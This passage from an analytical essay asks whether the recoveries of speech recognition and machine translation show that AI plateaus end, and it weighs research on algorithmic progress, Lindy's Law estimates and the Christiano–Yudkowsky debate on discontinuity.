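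Toral and colleagues (2018) reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test had been written in English and translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, judges rated the human translations significantly higher than the machine's. The parity result was accurate for the test Microsoft used, but the test was too easy to support the general claim.

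Caswell and Liang, engineers at Google, wrote in 2020 that the best translation systems lagged significantly behind people in all but the most specific tasks, and that quality in languages such as Yoruba and Malayalam needed much improvement. Google's older system had translated a single repeated Telugu letter as the name of an airport in Shenzhen.

The WMT comparison has since included large language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text and are not built only for translation. The organizers subtitled their 2024 report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. For the 2025 round, reported in *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, they selected harder texts and judged longer passages.

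## Using the two cases as an argument about later AI plateaus

People who say that AI progress has stalled often hear in reply that earlier stalls ended. Speech recognition and machine translation can support that reply with an argument in four steps:

1. Progress with the old methods stalled.
2. More data, money and tuning of the same kind would not have revived it.
3. A new method, deep neural networks, did revive it.
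4. So a plateau in AI need not be permanent.

The conclusion is modest, since one clear recovery would prove it. Claiming that the next plateau will probably end, or end soon, also requires knowing how often plateaus end and how long they last. Most published writers use only part of the argument, and some describe the history in a way that contradicts one of its steps.

### Whether progress stalled first

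In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) use statistical translation as a precedent for today's large language models. Their history begins in 2005, when Franz Och of Google showed at a workshop that translation scores rose each time his team doubled the language model's training text, up to more than a trillion words. Researchers in the audience feared that their work had become pointless. Neural translation later ended what Saphra and colleagues call a decade of "seemingly unbeatable growth".

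In this account, neural networks overtook a method that was still improving, which fits the Arabic results up to 2012 better than a stall does. A defender of the argument could still say that a stall was possible, because the head of Google Translate said progress had slowed just before the change, and nobody has comparable scores for English telephone speech between 2005 and 2010. Neither point shows that a stall happened. If there was no stall, the two cases show that a new method can beat an old one, but not how plateaus end.

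### Whether more of the same would have worked

The best-known argument that the earlier years were wasted is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. It describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on search or learning and uses far more computation. Sutton calls the effort spent on hand-coded knowledge "a colossal waste of researcher's time". In a DARPA competition in the 1970s, statistical systems beat speech programs with hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and he sees deep learning as the latest step in the same direction.

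However, the 1970s winners in Sutton's history used hidden Markov models, and neural networks later replaced a descendant of those models, the GMM-HMM. The GMM-HMM already learned from recordings, and the first successful deep hybrids kept its hand-made parts. The slowdown of the 2000s, if there was one, therefore affected the kind of method that Sutton counts as a winner. General methods that learn from data can also run into diminishing returns, so it isn't safe to assume that language models will keep improving just because they are such methods.

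Translation fits the idea of lost years better than speech recognition does. Researchers spent much of the statistical period trying to add grammar and meaning, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. Yet, as Saphra and colleagues point out, Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when it was retired. In speech, by contrast, the neural recognizers reused tied states and sequence training from the Gaussian systems.

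The old methods' learning curves were still rising, so we can't say that no amount of spending could have saved them. Saphra and colleagues give an economic explanation for why the money went elsewhere. Language models had fallen far behind what computers could handle, so a few laboratories made quick gains by catching up. After that, every further step required twice the text and twice the hardware. The richest laboratories ran out of affordable improvements well before more data stopped helping, and they looked for faster gains in other areas. Groups with less money benefited as computing became cheaper and software more efficient. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the WMT comparison for translation into English, which large commercial systems had dominated.

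### New method or more inputs

The effect of a new method is also hard to separate from the effect of growth in computing and data. Hybrid recognizers existed by around 1990, and neural translation by 1997. Sutton gives much of the credit to cheaper computing, and Saphra and colleagues write that new hardware made neural translation possible. Comparisons that used the same recordings for both systems are evidence for the method, but they did not hold computing fixed. The deep networks depended on graphics processors, so the improvement needed both the method and the hardware.

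Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the same entanglement in language models. They compared LSTMs, the kind of network that Sutskever and colleagues had used for translation, with transformers. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C / f(C). Suppose the old method's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) and the new one's in proportion to C^(−b), where b is larger than a. Then

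**f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)**

where k is a constant. If a is two thirds of b, a thousand times more computing makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. The computing used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate the advantage would grow by 60% a year even if nobody had another idea. A researcher who measured progress against the old method would see rapid improvement in algorithms, while one who measured it against the new method would see none.

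In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that by 2023 language models were 3,360 times more efficient than an LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and a factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and training data. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller improvements they tested added less than a factor of ten. These totals extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters.

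If they are roughly right, a small experiment can badly underestimate a new method. Saphra and colleagues encourage small laboratories to develop methods on cheap hardware, arguing that efficiency gains usually carry over to larger scales. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and neural translation, which looked hopeless with a few million words of training data, both seem to be important exceptions. A field on a plateau may therefore already have the method that will end the plateau, but also have good experimental reasons to reject that method.

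### Plateaus that people forget

Speech and translation come to mind because they recovered. Measuring how often plateaus end would require listing fields when they stall and then following all of them, including the ones that researchers abandon. If ten fields stalled and two recovered, a writer who remembered only those two would find a recovery rate of 100%.

The answer can also depend on the measure, as aviation shows. According to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2024), aircraft improved slowly until jets brought a leap in the late 1950s. Airliners today are hardly faster than in the 1960s, but they are much safer, cheaper to run and more fuel-efficient. The second plateau has therefore lasted about sixty years if measured by speed, but there was none in cost or safety. The editorial suggests that AI development could likewise shift its focus from capability to other goals, such as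 safety.

The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from 2026, tries to estimate the wait for a new method without a list of past cases. It answers people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The essay uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The figures in the essay follow from

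**P(wait longer than s years) = t / (t + s)**

Transformers were nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five years or less.

In 2010, the GMM-HMM had been the standard recognizer for about twenty years, so the same rule would have given a median wait of twenty more. The telephone experiment came a year later, and the rule gives a wait that short a probability of only 5%. This doesn't refute the rule, because anyone choosing 2010 as the year to ask would be doing so with hindsight. But it shows how little a single case can tell us about waiting times.

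The essay also predicts that if scaling stops working, laboratories will try the proposals they already have and find a successor within months. Machine translation changed methods nearly that fast, but the hybrid speech recognizer was available for about twenty years before it was widely adopted. The essay attributes such delays to a lack of computing power, which the leading laboratories now have. This is reasonable, but machines bought for one method may not suit the next, just as the clusters used to train Gaussian models did not suit neural networks.

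### Two cases or one

The two recoveries are weaker evidence because they did not happen independently. Statistical translation took its decision rule and n-gram language models from speech recognition. DARPA funded both fields, and IBM and BBN worked on both. Sutton writes that the success of statistics in speech led to a gradual change in all of language processing. Neural translation later used hardware and training methods that had already worked in speech.

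Suppose a plateau has a 50% chance of ending within a decade. The chance that two unrelated plateaus both end in that time is 25%. If both depend on the same advance, the chance is 50%, and seeing both end is no more informative than seeing one end. Speech recognition and machine translation fall somewhere in between, because translation also needed its own inventions, such as attention and subword units.

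A later plateau could also differ from both. According to *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (2025), translation was unusually well suited to methods that learn from data, because languages change slowly and professional translators had already produced plenty of good examples. The paper puts reliable reasoning at the other extreme. That example may be out of date, since the paper came out soon after laboratories began giving models extra time to reason. But the point about translation still limits how far the precedent applies.

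### Jumps and smooth curves

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI, debated whether AI progress comes in jumps. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the underlying question as whether improvement comes mainly from existing systems improving along their current curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones.

Christiano expected mostly smooth progress in fields where many well-funded groups compete. He said he would be surprised if a clever idea in such a field did more good than spending four times as much on computing. He accepted machine translation as evidence against this view. By his reading of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the new design cut the computing needed by a factor of about ten for English to French and about a hundred for English to German. But he thought many other cases outweighed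 this one, and he expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. Yudkowsky expected more such gains. He thought that individual methods tend to saturate, that new ones sometimes break the trend upwards, and that AGI would need at least one more big insight.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where deep learning came from. Yudkowsky gave most weight to an early insight, the layer-by-layer pre-training that Hinton's group used before it applied its networks to speech. Christiano thought deep learning came from many smaller ideas accumulating. The telephone results support Christiano, since pre-training made little difference to the final network. But they can't show how much pre-training helped revive interest in deep networks.

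The benchmark records are also evidence for smooth progress, since the best published speech scores did not jump in 2011. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of argument in general, because anyone who looks back can find some graph that is smooth. The objection has less force here, since both fields had chosen word error rate and BLEU long before neural networks overtook older methods. But if the broader trend was smooth, neural networks continued it instead of reviving it, and the story of a plateau followed by a recovery mostly describes one method.

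### The argument over language models

In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on translating with LSTMs, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the long first stage of training a language model, using huge amounts of text. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* quotes him but replies that pre-training is only one part of developing a model. The critic Gary Marcus thought events were bearing out his earlier warning that more data and computing alone would not lead to AGI. He added that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, merely summarize past observations and are not laws of physics.

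Much of the argument concerned test-time compute, which gives a model more time to work on each answer. Willison (2024), summarizing an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, describes it as the new focus after two years without a convincing leap beyond GPT-4. A sceptical essay in Fortune (2025) also describes it as the next thing to scale, but presents this as a sign that the old kind of scaling had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. An optimist could describe the same change as continued progress by a different method. Test-time compute is a new technique that also uses more computing, so it is as hard to classify as the neural networks of 2011.

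Small models raise a similar problem. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* discusses Sara Hooker's case against relying on size. One of her examples is Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine quality. But a small model can train on more text than a large one with the same compute, so having fewer parameters doesn't mean it used less data or compute.

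*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that language models were still improving with additional computing in 2026. If so, the plateau that people announced in 2024 had not arrived, and nobody could yet use it to test the precedent.

In an internal Google note quoted by Willison (2024), Eric Lehman drew a different warning from translation. He wrote that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. Google's investment in neural networks paid off, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks. Lehman feared that the same could happen to Google's search engine.
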